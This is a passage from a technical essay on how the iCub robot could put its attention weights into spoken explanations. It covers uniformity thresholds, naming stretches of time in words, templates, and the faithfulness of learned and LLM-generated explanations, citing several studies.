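A program can also check whether the weights as a whole are uneven enough before it looks for a peak. Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018), in *Paying Attention to Attention*, developed a measure of this unevenness while working on customer-service chats. A classifier read customers' conversations with two airlines' virtual assistants turn by turn to decide when to hand them over to a human. Each turn was coloured by its attention weight, which was meant to show the human which turns had led to the handover. In some conversations the weights were nearly equal, so all the turns looked about the same and the human had to read the whole chat while the customer waited.

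Their measure starts from the entropy of the weights w_i, which is highest when all weights are equal:

H = Σ w_i log₂(1/w_i)

The perplexity, 2^H, converts this into something like the number of steps that effectively share the weight. It is 10 for ten equal weights and 1 if a single step has all the weight. The measure of uniformity is then

α = N − perplexity

where N is the number of steps. An α of 0 means that the weights are exactly equal, and larger values mean that they are less even.

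Freeman and colleagues again set the cutoff by human judgement. At a cutoff of 0.5, 20% of the 1,268 conversations that needed a handover counted as uniform, but these included rows such as 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which they did not consider uniform. They inspected 100 random conversations for each of several cutoffs and chose 0.18, because rows below that value looked uniform to them 90% of the time. At that cutoff, 138 conversations (10.9%) counted as uniform.

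Freeman and colleagues' cutoff and iCub's threshold can give different results. For example, if three neighbours out of ten weights are at 0.12 and the other seven share the remaining 0.64, the window is exactly at iCub's threshold, and any increase would trigger a cue. But the perplexity is 9.92, so α is about 0.08, well inside the range that Freeman and colleagues call uniform. For α to reach 0.18, the three weights would have to rise to about 0.13 each, which corresponds to θ = 0.03 in iCub's rule.

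Neither value is correct in an absolute sense, and α also depends on sequence length. If 30 weights out of 100 are at 1.2 times the uniform weight, the pattern is the same as in the ten-frame example, but α is ten times as large, about 0.83, and the row no longer counts as uniform. In a two-turn conversation, weights of 0.29 and 0.71 give an α of 0.17 and count as uniform, although one is more than twice the other. A fixed cutoff for α therefore becomes more lenient as sequences get longer, while a fixed θ becomes stricter. Dividing the perplexity by N solves this problem, giving 0.99 for both the ten-frame and the 100-frame example.

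The measure also ignores order. Three weights of 0.13 give the same α whether they are adjacent or at frames 1, 5 and 10, but there is a stretch of time to name only when they are adjacent. A cue program would therefore also need the sliding window.

### Using changes in the weights

For the conversations with uniform weights, Freeman and colleagues looked at how the weights had changed along the way. The classifier computes new weights whenever a turn arrives, and weights that are equal at the end may have been uneven earlier. They checked each turn for three kinds of change:

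- The weights switch from uniform to uneven, or back, when the turn arrives.
- The turn's own score changes by at least 0.095 when a later turn arrives.
- The turn's score changes by at least 0.124 on average with each later turn.

The more of these three changes a turn shows, the darker its colour. In one conversation, a customer asked about the status of a reservation several times in different words. The final weights were all the same, but the new method gave the darkest colour to the turn in which the customer wrote the full question with the booking number.

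There is some evidence that the changes are related to the classifier's decision. Of the 1,589 switches from uniform to uneven weights, 710 (45%) coincided with a handover, compared with 22 (8%) of the 259 switches in the other direction. Computing the colours took 0.9 milliseconds per conversation, so the method would be fast enough for a robot.

To evaluate the colours, the team took the 138 uniform conversations and removed those that the classifier had got wrong, which left 85. Three reviewers rated from 0 to 10 how well the colours picked out the turns that had led to the handover, and the average was 6. Freeman and colleagues call this adequate, but it is hard to interpret because the reviewers rated no other way of colouring the same conversations. The reviewers' agreement with the colours is again evidence of plausibility, which can differ from faithfulness to the classifier. In one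 example, a customer asking about travelling with a pet used the phrase "live animal embargos", and the method gave that turn a high value. Freeman and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacted to the word "live", because customers who want a human often ask for a "live" representative. A reviewer might mark this down, but it could correctly show what the classifier had learned.

iCub's network also computes new weights with each estimate, so a program could track them in the same way. It could not compare the weights directly, because every frame's weight falls as more frames arrive: the uniform weight drops from 0.1 to 0.05 between the tenth frame and the twentieth. Freeman and colleagues used the scores before normalisation for the second and third kinds of change, which avoids the problem. Multiplying each weight by the current k would be another solution.

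A cue from such a program would need different wording, for example that the robot's attention shifted most in the middle. It would also be another rule that finds something in almost every sequence. With the new colours, none of the 1,268 conversations counted as uniform at the 0.5 cutoff. That helps someone who has to skim a chat quickly, but they can no longer learn when no turn stood out.

### What silence tells a listener

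iCub can give no cue even when part of the utterance stood out. This happens when a single frame has a high weight but its neighbours don't, when two short peaks are too far apart to share a window, or when an utterance is so long that a fixed θ is hard to exceed. Listeners may naturally take the silence to mean that nothing stood out, and those who don't know about the threshold may instead think the robot didn't hear the speaker or isn't sure of its answer.

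Truly even weights are also ambiguous, because the network may have found useful evidence in every frame, or its attention may have little effect on the classification. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) describes a test that fixes all attention weights at the same value and measures how well the classifier still works. On three text-classification tasks, learned attention brought little or no improvement, and the paper argues that attention can't serve as an explanation where the model doesn't need it. iCub's network classifies about as well without frame attention as with it, so a lack of cues may be due more to the network than to the speaker.

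A designer can at least have the robot say that attention was spread evenly. In the first version of their paper, Bečková and colleagues listed the robot's options as the beginning, the end or "throughout", but the later version replaced "throughout" with "the middle". The robot in their demonstration also explained itself after every utterance, which they chose for the study although they knew it might interrupt the conversation. A strict threshold doesn't fit well with explaining every time, unless the robot has something to say when no time window passes the threshold.

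The robot shouldn't say "throughout" every time the window rule fails, because the word suits even weights but would be wrong for two separate peaks. A better design combines the two tests. If a window passes, the robot names the region. If no window passes and the perplexity is close to k, it says that no part stood out. Otherwise, it leaves time out of the explanation. In all three cases it can still mention that it relied on the speaker's non-verbal behaviour.

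### Missed and spurious cues

Any threshold leads to two kinds of error: missed cues, where the robot gives no cue even though a stretch of the utterance did stand out, and spurious cues, which come from noise. Raising θ reduces spurious cues but increases missed ones.

The share of cues that are spurious also depends on how often an utterance has a stretch that really stands out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 utterances do. With a low threshold, the robot gives a cue for 60 of those 100 and for 5% of the other 900, which is 45. So 43% of its cues are spurious, even though it rarely gives one for an ordinary utterance. With a higher threshold, it might give a cue for only 40 of the 100 and for 1% of the rest, which is 9. The spurious share falls to 18%, but the number of missed cues rises from 40 to 60.

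For a robot in conversation, the higher threshold is usually better. If the robot misses a cue, the listener goes without information they probably didn't ask for, but reporting a spurious cue interrupts the conversation with something false. A lower threshold suits an employee who takes over a chat, because they can check a highlighted turn quickly and would have to read everything if nothing were highlighted. It also suits an engineer looking for faults in a classifier, who may want to see even weak peaks and discard most of them.

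A designer has to decide what counts as standing out before measuring the actual error rates. If people's judgements are the standard, as they were for both 0.02 and 0.18, the threshold will favour cues that sound right. The alternative is to record a set of utterances, remove the named stretch from each, and choose the lowest θ at which this usually changes the classifier's output more than removing a random stretch of the same length. If no θ does this, the weights aren't a suitable basis for the cue.

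## Naming the stretch of time in words

When a window passes the threshold, the program has the exact frame numbers, for example frames 3 to 5 of ten, while the listener hears only "the beginning", "the middle" or "the end". This keeps the cue short, but the robot's wording then depends on where the designer draws the boundaries, and listeners may draw them somewhere else.

### From a window to a region

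Bečková and colleagues chose three regions for simplicity. They don't give the boundaries between the regions or say which window to use if several pass the threshold. A simple version would divide the sequence into thirds, take the window with the highest average, and name the region that contains the window's central frame. The examples below assume this version, with a three-frame window and a threshold of 0.12.

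Ten frames don't divide evenly into a beginning, middle and end. The symmetrical choice is three, four and three frames. But suppose a program assigns a frame to the beginning if its number is below k/3, where k is the number of frames, to the middle if it is at least k/3 but below 2k/3, and to the end otherwise. The regions then have four, three and three frames if numbering starts at 0, as it does in most programming languages, or three, three and four if it starts at 1.

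The robot is also more likely to name the middle by chance. A three-frame window can't be centred on the first or last frame, so the eight possible windows are centred on frames 2 to 9. With the symmetrical division, two of these centres are in the beginning, four in the middle and two in the end. If noise triggered a cue and every window were equally likely, the robot would name the middle half the time.

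### How much detail the words lose

Information theory measures such losses in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the peak is equally likely to be at any of ten frames, naming the frame conveys log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Naming one of three equally likely regions conveys log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, less than half as much. A ten-second utterance has 125 frames at 12.5 frames per second, so naming the frame would convey 6.97 bits, while naming the region would still convey only 1.58.

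The words also cover very different lengths of time. A third of ten frames lasts about 0.27 seconds, roughly the length of a syllable, and few listeners could recall what the speaker's face did in that time. A third of a ten-second utterance lasts 3.3 seconds, long enough for a speaker to look at the robot, at the other person and back again. A listener who hears "The end mattered most" can't tell which of these looks had the high weights.

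The same moment can have different names in utterances of different lengths. A head turn 0.6 seconds after the start is at frame 8, which is the end of a 10-frame utterance, the middle of a 20-frame one and the beginning of a 30-frame one.

### Four rows of weights that the cue describes badly

Each row of weights in this table adds up to 1. The regions are frames 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10.

| Pattern | Weights of frames 1 to 10 | Highest window | Region named |
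|---|---|---|---|
| Peak across a boundary | 0.09, 0.08, 0.13, 0.14, 0.13, 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.08 | Frames 3–5, average 0.133 | Middle |
| Two peaks | 0.13, 0.14, 0.13, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04, 0.13, 0.15, 0.13 | Frames 8–10, average 0.137 | End |
| Plateau | 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | Five windows tie at 0.130 | Beginning or middle |
| One-frame spike | 0.12, 0.13, 0.12, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.06, 0.19, 0.06 | Frames 1–3, average 0.123 | Beginning |

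In the first row, the boundary between the beginning and the middle runs through the peak. The central frame is frame 4, so the robot names the middle. If the designer moved the boundary one frame later, frame 4 would belong to the beginning, and the robot would say that the beginning mattered most, even though the classifier, its weights and its answer were the same.

Such peaks are probably common, since four of the eight possible windows cross a boundary. Scaling the window to cover 30% of the frames in every utterance makes them even more common. With 100 frames, 58 of the 71 possible windows cross a boundary.

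The second row could come from a speaker who looks at the robot when starting to talk and again when finishing. Both peaks pass the threshold, but the robot mentions only the end, because the average there is higher, though by less than 0.004. It leaves out a stretch with 40% of the weight. A program that stopped at the first window above the threshold would name the beginning instead. One that calculated the average position of the weight would get frame 5.5 and name the middle, where the weights are lowest.

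In the plateau, two of the tied windows are centred in the beginning and three in the middle. With real weights, tiny differences would decide which window is chosen. Neither "beginning" nor "middle" conveys that everything except the end had the same weight. "Throughout", which Bečková and colleagues offered in their first version, would come closer. But a plateau over the whole utterance could never trigger a cue under the threshold rule, because the ten weights add up to 1 and so at most eight can exceed 0.12.

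The spike in the last row is the highest weight in the table, nearly twice the uniform weight, but its neighbours are so low that no window containing it averages more than 0.11. A slight rise over the first three frames passes the threshold, so the robot names the beginning even though the highest weight is near the end. Averaging can therefore suppress the cue or make it refer to the wrong region.

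### The beginning of what?

Bečková and colleagues describe the first region as the beginning of "the interaction" in one place and as part of the speaker's utterance in another. A restaurant guest could take "the interaction" to include everything since they sat down. But the program divides the sequence of frames it analysed, which may not match the utterance either.

The sequence may start late. In the demonstration, an experimenter gave the robot the speaker's position, and the robot turned towards the speaker before estimating the addressee. If someone starts talking while the robot is still turning, the first analysed frame comes after their first words.

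The sequence may also end late. The robot treats an utterance as finished after 1.5 seconds of silence, and Bečková and colleagues don't specify whether the network also analyses the frames from that silence. If it does, a three-second utterance becomes a 4.5-second sequence whose last third is silence. "The end" would then refer to how the speaker looked after they stopped talking, and "the middle" to the second half of what they said.

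Pauses cause a related problem, because the robot uses only silence to separate utterances. If a speaker hesitates for more than 1.5 seconds mid-sentence, the robot treats the rest as a new utterance, and "the beginning" means the words after the pause. The team asked participants to leave clear pauses between utterances and not to talk at the same time, instructions that guests in a real restaurant would not have had.

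Mazzola, Rea and Sciutti (2023), in *Real-time Addressee Estimation*, describe an earlier model for iCub that classifies ten-frame sequences separately and then combines the estimates for each utterance. A four-second utterance contains five such sequences, each with its own beginning, so a cue that refers to a beginning would also have to identify the sequence. In their pilot experiment, a programmer launched the model by hand at the start of each utterance, so the timing of the first frame depended on how quickly the programmer reacted.

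A designer can avoid some of this confusion by leaving out the frames from the final silence and having the robot say "the beginning of what you just said". The robot should not say "the beginning of our conversation" unless the network has analysed the whole conversation.

### Different people, different times

Even people who agree on the sequence may divide it differently, and there is good evidence of this from weather forecasting. In *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases*, Reiter and Sripada compared 1,119 forecasts for offshore oil rigs, written by five meteorologists, with the computer predictions the meteorologists had used. When a forecaster wrote that the wind would change "by evening", the researchers looked up when the predictions showed that wind.

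One forecaster used "by evening" to mean 18:00 in 27 of 34 cases, and another used it to mean midnight in 80 of 91. "By midday" was much less ambiguous, meaning 12:00 in 191 of 239 cases. The matching method found the expected time in only 86% of cases for phrases with an obvious meaning, such as "by midnight", but errors of that size can't explain such a large difference between two forecasters.

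Meanings varied most for words that name a whole period, such as "morning" or "evening", without "early", "mid" or "late". "The beginning" is the same kind of expression. Its meaning may vary less than that of "evening", because it doesn't depend on people's daily routines. But in an eight-second utterance, a listener might still take it to mean the first word or two when the program uses it for the first 2.7 seconds.

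*Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, a blog post from the text-generation software company Arria, gives an example from the same research of how misunderstanding a time phrase can have practical consequences. If a forecaster expects heavy winds at 18:00 and writes "by evening", rig staff who take this to mean midnight might plan to unload a supply boat at 21:00.

Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, suggest choosing words that most people understand in the same way, using them consistently, and adding redundant information where a misunderstanding is likely. Consistency mainly helps people who read many texts from the same system, because they can learn how it uses words, which someone who meets a restaurant robot once cannot do. iCub's words are also harder to learn than a single forecaster's "by evening", because "the end" always means the last third,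 which can be 0.27 seconds long or 3.3. A redundant phrase such as "the end, about the last two seconds" would help both repeat and one-time listeners, but takes longer to say.

### Boundaries that overlap

Fuzzy logic represents words that have no sharp boundaries. An item can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1, so a frame can be partly in the beginning and partly in the middle. Researchers have long used fuzzy methods to describe data in words, and *Fuzzy quantification for linguistic data analysis and data mining* (2018) applies them to expressions of time. Verbal summaries of time series are used in many areas, including elderly care, driving simulation and the study of how people walk, according to *A Framework for Generating Explanations from Temporal Personal Health Data* (2020).

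A weather program comes closest to iCub's task. Ramos-Soto, Bugarín and colleagues (2014), in *Linguistic Descriptions for Automatic Generation of Textual Short-Term Weather Forecasts*, built GALiWeather to write forecasts for each of the 315 municipalities in Galicia, in north-western Spain. The data contain twelve sky conditions, for the morning, afternoon and night of four days. The program divides them into a beginning, a middle ("half") and an end, using fuzzy sets, and calculates a score for each combination of period and cloud type:

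score = Σ m_i s_i, for i from 1 to 12

Here m_i is the degree to which time point i belongs to the period, and s_i is 1 if the sky has that cloud type at that point and 0 if not. Each period gets the cloud type with the highest score. For instance, if four time points belonged fully to the beginning and three of them were clear, "clear" would score at least 3.

GALiWeather describes the periods one by one only if the best score in every period is at least 3. A lower best score means that no cloud type clearly dominates that period, so the program describes the four days as a whole, with labels such as "occasional" and "predominant". For rain, it records when each episode starts and ends instead of using the three periods.

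iCub's program could use all three ideas. Suppose that frame 3 belongs two-thirds to the beginning and one-third to the middle, that frame 4 has the opposite proportions, and that the robot names two regions whenever the central frame belongs less than 80% to either. For the peak at frames 3 to 5, it would say "from the beginning into the middle". Moving the overlap one frame later would make frame 4 two-thirds beginning and one-third middle, and the sentence would stay the same. There would still be a boundary between frames that get one name and frames that get two, but crossing it would change the sentence less than a switch from "the beginning" to "the middle". For the plateau, the program could fall back on a quantity and say "most of the utterance". It could treat the two peaks as separate episodes and name both.

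Fuzzy sets don't resolve differences between people, however. The 2002 paper by Reiter and Sripada cites an experiment in which people had to call coloured squares red or blue. They disagreed, and they still disagreed when they could give degrees of truth instead of a yes or no. A designer who gives frame 4 a membership of one-third in "the beginning" has still chosen that number for everyone. GALiWeather's texts passed a thorough check by an expert meteorologist, but one expert's approval can't show that all readers will understand "the beginning" the same way.

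### Other wordings and what they cost

A more exact cue usually takes longer to say. The times in this table assume 150 words a minute:

| Remedy | Example | Words | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "The end mattered most." | 4 | 1.6 s |
| Finer regions | "The second fifth mattered most." | 5 | 2.0 s |
| Two regions | "The beginning and the end mattered most." | 7 | 2.8 s |
| Spoken word | "The moment when you said 'menu' mattered most." | 8 | 3.2 s |
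| Time | "The part from two to three seconds in mattered most." | 10 | 4.0 s |

Even the shortest sentence takes twice as long as a ten-frame utterance.

Five regions convey 2.32 bits instead of the 1.58 conveyed by three, but they add boundaries. In a ten-frame sequence, each region would have only two frames, so every three-frame window would cross a boundary. "The second fifth" is also an odd phrase in conversation. For long utterances, the program could instead add "the very beginning" and "the very end" for the first and last second.

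Naming two regions takes about a second longer than naming one. With three regions, the robot can choose from seven combinations, which convey up to 2.81 bits. The connecting words should show whether attention has two separate peaks ("the beginning and the end") or one peak across a boundary ("from the beginning into the middle"). The robot should not name two regions too readily, though, because together they cover about two-thirds of the utterance.

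Times are exact, but a listener can't easily recall what happened between two and three seconds into an utterance, and the robot may not have started timing at the speaker's first word. Times are much more useful in a written log, where a developer can find the same moment in the video.

A spoken word is easier to remember, and a short one lasts about as long as a three-frame window. iCub already turns speech into text, but it would also need to timestamp each word on the same clock as the video. If the speaker said "menu" twice, the robot would have to specify which time it meant, and if the transcription was wrong, it might quote a word nobody said. The phrase "when you said 'menu'" can also mislead, because it suggests that the word influenced the estimate, but the network that estimates the addressee receives only the face and posture. "How you looked while saying 'menu'" is more accurate.

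The robot could instead refer to a visible event, as in "when you turned your head". That would need a separate program to detect head turns, and it would suggest that the turn caused the estimate, which the weights don't establish.

A plot can show all the weights without adding to the spoken sentence. Bečková and colleagues drew one for their paper, with a dot for each frame whose size and colour represent its weight. Such a plot would show all four patterns in the earlier table, including the spike. But none of the five displays on the robot's television showed the weights over time, so a designer would have to add a sixth. Viewers already found the graphics more intrusive than the robot's facial expressions, and the displays sometimes flickered when the network connection was overloaded. A plot is therefore better suited to a developer's screen than to a conversation.

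For iCub, naming two regions is probably the best first step. It requires no new sensors or transcripts, and it would improve the cue for the first three patterns. The spike would need a shorter window with its own threshold. The program can also log the exact frame numbers and their weights without lengthening the spoken cue. A developer will need those numbers to test whether the classifier's answer depended on those frames.

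## Writing the sentence

After choosing a region, the program has to name it in a sentence. iCub uses a template, a fixed sentence with a gap for the region's name. Other systems train a network on explanations written by people, or give the importance scores to a language model and ask it to explain them. Both methods can produce more varied text than a template, but they can also make claims that nobody has checked.

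### Templates and their verbs

A template can be wrong in what fills the gap or in the fixed words around it. The gap is easy to get right, because the program copies the region's name. The fixed words are harder, because the designer writes them once and they then have to be true of every utterance. Most of the risk is in the verb:

| Sentence | What it claims | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
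| "I gave the end the most weight." | The attention weights were highest at the end. | The weights |
| "My answer depended on the end." | Without the end, the answer would have been different. | A deletion test |
| "I decided at the end." | The answer settled only at the end. | A prefix test |
| "I chose this answer because of the end." | The end counted in favour of the answer. | Signed contributions and a deletion test |
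| "I only looked at the end." | The network ignored everything else. | Nothing would help, since iCub's network processes every frame. |

If the verb changes, the region may have to change too. In the earlier four-step example, the correct sentences would be "I gave the end the most weight", "My answer depended on the beginning" and "I decided in the middle".

iCub names the part that most affected its estimate, which sounds like a claim about dependence, although the program has only read the weights. "I gave the end a little more weight than the rest" would be accurate for most of its cues. It is a less impressive sentence, but nearly uniform weights don't support a stronger one.

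Feldhus and colleagues collected variations on "important" for their templates, but these phrases make different claims. They include words that the model "focused on the most", words that it used to make its prediction, and words that "caused the model to predict this outcome". A program that alternated between these phrases for variety would describe the same scores as attention in one sentence and causation in the next. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that putting scores into words doesn't solve the problem of causality.

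A template can also be wrong when no importance score is high. Pourghasem's master's thesis, which compares templates with a language model, uses a dataset in which a series belongs to class 1 if its first signal contains a spike and to class 0 if it doesn't. When no score is high enough, the template for non-experts states that the decision "was not based on any specific feature or time step". This is misleading for a series without a spike. The classifier tells the two classes apart almost perfectly, so it must be using the first signal, and a spike there would have changed its answer. The scores are low because the signal has no spike. It would have been correct to write "No time step had a high importance score".

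Such mistakes are at least easy to find, because a designer can read every sentence a template can produce. Templates are also fast. Once the importance scores were available, Feldhus and colleagues' program wrote explanations for 25,000 film reviews in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, or less than 5 milliseconds each.

### Generators trained on human explanations

A network trained on human explanations can generate sentences that vary in wording and describe what happened in the video. The content of those sentences depends on what the people were explaining.

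Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Attentive Explanations*, distinguish introspective explanations, which describe how a network reached its decision ("The network focused on this region"), from justifications, which give evidence that the decision is right ("This person is skiing because he is on a snowy hill wearing skis"). To train a network that writes justifications, they showed people photographs together with the correct activity and asked how one could tell. The resulting sentences explain why the answer is correct and contain no information about any classifier.

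Their network has one attention map for choosing the answer and another for writing the sentence, and the two can differ. For photographs of skiers, the answering map focused on the skis and legs, while the writing map focused on other evidence, which the sentence mentioned. A similar generator for iCub might choose "robot" because of the beginning of an utterance but write about the end, where the speaker's glance was more obvious to a human observer.

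In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent this by tying the two kinds of attention together. Their controller predicts a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video, spreading attention weights over a grid of 240 regions in each frame. A separate generator writes what the car is doing and why, for example that it is slowing down because the light is red. The generator learned from about 26,000 annotations of 77 hours of driving, written by people who imagined they were driving instructors and described what the driver did and why.

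With strong alignment, the generator receives image features that the controller's attention has already weighted, so it can't attend to other regions. With weak alignment, the generator has its own weights, but training penalises it when they differ from the controller's. If the controller gives region i the weight a_i and the generator gives it g_i, the penalty for a frame is

Σ a_i log(a_i / g_i), over all regions i

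This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when the two maps are the same. Suppose there are three regions and the controller's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the generator's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.03. If the generator's weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, with most of the attention on a region that the controller nearly ignored, the penalty is 0.70.

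Kim and colleagues compared both versions with a generator that had no alignment. On CIDEr-D, which measures how closely a text matches human sentences, the unaligned generator scored 62.0, against up to 66.1 with strong alignment and 69.5 with weak alignment. Human judges saw a smaller difference. Of the explanations for 250 video clips, they accepted 64.0% with no alignment, 62.4% with strong alignment and 66.0% with weak alignment, so the best version was ahead of the unaligned one by five clips.

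Neither measure tests faithfulness, since both give high scores to sentences a human observer would find right. In one more informative clip, the controller's attention was on the vehicle in front, and the aligned generators wrote that this vehicle was moving slowly. The unaligned generator did not mention that vehicle and wrote that the car was turning right.

The team also trained the controller to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. With weak alignment, this raised the CIDEr-D score from 64.2 to 69.5, while the controller's average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared. A designer could try the same with iCub's frame weights, though sharper weights don't necessarily reflect the classifier's decision more accurately.

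The alignment applies to regions within each frame but does not tie the generator's weights over the frames to the controller, so the generator could describe the right part of the picture at the wrong moment. A designer could apply the same penalty to the frame weights, but iCub's are almost equal, so this would mainly train the generator to spread its attention evenly across frames.

*Faithful Attention Explainer* (Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci, 2024) tries to match individual words to the image regions they describe. A generator that writes one word at a time usually computes its attention from the words it has already written, so the weights may fit the previous word better than the next one. In this system, an additional network processes the generated sentence forwards and backwards, and its output is used to compute new attention weights for each word. Training penalises the difference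 between the old and new weights. In a description of a bird, this should link the word "belly" to the bird's belly in the image.

A sentence can mention a bird's belly even if the belly didn't matter to the classifier. To address this, Rong and colleagues offer an optional step called attention enforcement, which replaces the generator's attention weights with a Grad-CAM map of the classifier while the generator writes. To measure faithfulness, they find the labelled body part closest to the map's highest point. A sentence that doesn't mention this part scores 0, and one that does is scored on how well its description of the part matches human descriptions. On bird photographs, the average score was 39.4 out of 100 without enforcement and 44.3 with it, so the sentences often left out or misdescribed the part that Grad-CAM had marked. Because Grad-CAM is used both to guide the sentences and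 to score them, even a high score wouldn't establish that the classifier's decision depended on the belly.

Strong alignment guarantees that a generator draws on the regions its classifier attended to, and weak alignment makes this more likely. Neither guarantees that the words describe what the classifier used in those regions. Suppose a region contains both a red traffic light and another car's brake lights. If the controller reacted to the brake lights, a perfectly aligned generator may still write "because the light is red", since driving instructors often give that reason. Kim and colleagues point out that their training sentences are rationalisations by observers, who had no access to the driver's thoughts or the controller's computations. They also note that a region with high attention may have no effect on the controller. An earlier system tested for such regions and filtered them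 out, which removed about 60% of the highly attended pixels, but Kim and colleagues left this step for future work.

Designers can avoid observers' rationalisations by training language models on descriptions of the scores themselves. Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei, in *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, asked eight computer scientists to describe charts of importance scores. Even with these experts, only 469 of the 700 texts passed a check for accuracy. The researchers then trained two language models, BART and T5, on those texts. They replaced feature names with codes such as F4, so that the models couldn't infer a feature's importance from its name, and put the real names back afterwards.

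In a check of 30 cases, 25% to 42% of the sentences were wrong or made no sense, depending on the version of BART that wrote them. The error rate was only 3% to 22% for sentences naming the most important features, but about half or more for sentences about loosely defined groups, such as "all the remaining features". A cue like "The end got the most weight" is the easier kind of sentence, but a template gets it right every time.

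### Giving the scores to a language model

A prompted language model can write the explanation without being trained on example explanations. Pourghasem gave Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, the importance scores for a time series and asked it to explain the classifier's prediction.

The scores came from temporal integrated gradients, a method separate from the classifier, and not from attention weights. For each time step, the method cuts off everything that comes later. It then moves the last reading of one signal gradually from a baseline value x′ to its real value x and measures how the output responds:

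score = (x − x′) × average slope of the output between x′ and x

A positive score means the reading pushed the output towards the class, and a negative score means it pushed the output away. The score comes closer than an attention weight to testing whether the output depends on the reading, but it measures the effect only for the shortened series, not the whole one.

The spike dataset contains 1,000 artificial series with three signals and 80 time steps each. Because the important steps are known, Pourghasem could check the scores before putting them into words. For a transformer with 99.5% accuracy, the scores matched the true spikes almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.96 out of 1, so any errors in the text came mostly from the language model.

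At first, the model had trouble comparing the scores when they came as a long list in scientific notation. Rounding them to two decimals helped, but the model still gave vague ranges, such as steps 35 to 39, when only one step mattered. Numbering the steps solved this for series with a spike, but for series without one, the model kept presenting scores close to zero as important. Naming the attribution method and its possible range of values made no difference.

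Pourghasem then tried two ways of using the k-means cutoffs. One prompt contained all 240 scores and told the model that only values above 1.13 were influential. The other contained only the points above the cutoff, or a note that there were none. The thesis reports the project's own ratings, from 1 to 5, of the resulting texts for ten series with a spike and ten without:

| | All scores and a cutoff | Only points above the cutoff |
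|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the scores | 3.80 | 5.00 |
| – series with a spike | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| – series without a spike | 2.60 | 5.00 |
| Completeness | 4.85 | 5.00 |
| Clarity | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.10 | 5.00 |

The entire difference in faithfulness comes from the series without a spike. In some of the texts about these series, the model wrote that a value near zero was above the cutoff. In others, it correctly wrote that no point was influential but then described how certain steps had contributed. The texts were still clear, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt them.

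The filtered prompt's perfect score is less impressive because an ordinary program had already decided which points mattered, and the language model only had to put a short list into a sentence. People on the project, not independent readers, also gave the ratings.

A different error appeared with Pourghasem's other dataset, which contains real data from phones that 30 people wore at the waist while walking, climbing or descending stairs, sitting, standing or lying down. Each sample has nine movement signals over 2.56 seconds. The classifier, a recurrent network, identified 90.5% of the activities correctly. To get more interesting explanations, Pourghasem told the language model where the phone was and which way its sensors pointed. The language model then began to treat importance scores as sensor readings. For instance, it wrote that strong upward acceleration at the beginning had led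 the classifier to choose "standing". But the high number was the importance of the acceleration signal, and the acceleration itself could have been low.

Instructing the model not to infer sensor values or movements eliminated this error. Pourghasem also tried adding the real sensor values, but the texts became generic and repetitive and focused less on the scores. The model also made little use of the difference between positive and negative scores.

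A language model could easily make the same mistake with iCub. If the prompt mentions a speaker's face and a high weight at the end, the model might write "You turned towards me at the end", even though the weight contains no information about a turn.

### Which texts people preferred

For the movement data, Pourghasem also asked 12 people to compare the language model's texts with templates. Three counted as experts because they were familiar with explainable AI. The non-expert template listed up to three signals, with up to three time steps for each and the direction of their influence. The expert template also gave the scores and included more points. Each person rated both texts for 12 samples, which were shown with plots of the signals and the scores.

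Participants preferred the language model's text in 77.8% of the 144 responses. Experts preferred the template in 6% of their responses and non-experts in 11%, and the rest expressed no preference. Both groups found the language model's text clearer and more helpful.

The non-experts also rated it as more faithful, although the templates were faithful to the scores by construction. The experts' faithfulness ratings did not differ significantly. Pourghasem suspects that the non-experts rated the templates lower because the templates were less clear. The templates' length limit may have contributed too. Participants were asked to check each text against the plot of scores, and one non-expert complained that the template left out relevant points. Omissions make a text less complete rather than unfaithful, but someone comparing a short list with a busy plot could easily rate the list as less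 faithful.

The result is uncertain because only nine non-experts took part. The statistical test compared individual ratings, and 108 ratings from nine people are much weaker evidence than ratings from 108 people. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanations of time series, and that many studies use improvised measures or small groups of people.

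Expert participants found text and plots together most helpful in 81% of responses, and non-experts did in 68%. A listener who hears only a spoken cue has no plot to check it against.

Feldhus and colleagues found a similar preference when they gave GPT-3.5 the words of a text, each followed by an importance score. On film reviews, people rated its explanations 5.88 out of 7 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.67 for templates. They also guessed the classifier's answer correctly more often with GPT-3.5's explanations (94.1% vs. 87.5%). On news articles, they guessed correctly slightly less often (77.6% vs. 79.5%).

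But the explanations were less faithful to the scores. GPT-3.5 often left out the highest-scoring words when they were unintuitive, and in one review it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It interpreted negative scores correctly for all the news articles but for only 72.5% of the film reviews, where it often confused them with negative sentiment. Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model to predict the classifier's answer from the explanation alone. For film reviews, this model was right 94.3% of the time with template explanations but only 81.3% with GPT-3.5's. For news articles, the figures were 91.9% and 69.2%.

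People may have done better because they also read the original text. GPT-3.5 also knew the classifier's answer when it wrote the explanation. The researchers removed the answer and similar words, but a sentence about how much the reviewer enjoyed the film still reveals the answer.

In the study's questionnaire, participants rated the templates 4.00 out of 5 for being concise and quick to read, and GPT-3.5's texts 2.38. Brevity matters even more in speech, because a robot talking in the middle of a conversation has less time to explain itself.

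### Stronger models and automatic checks

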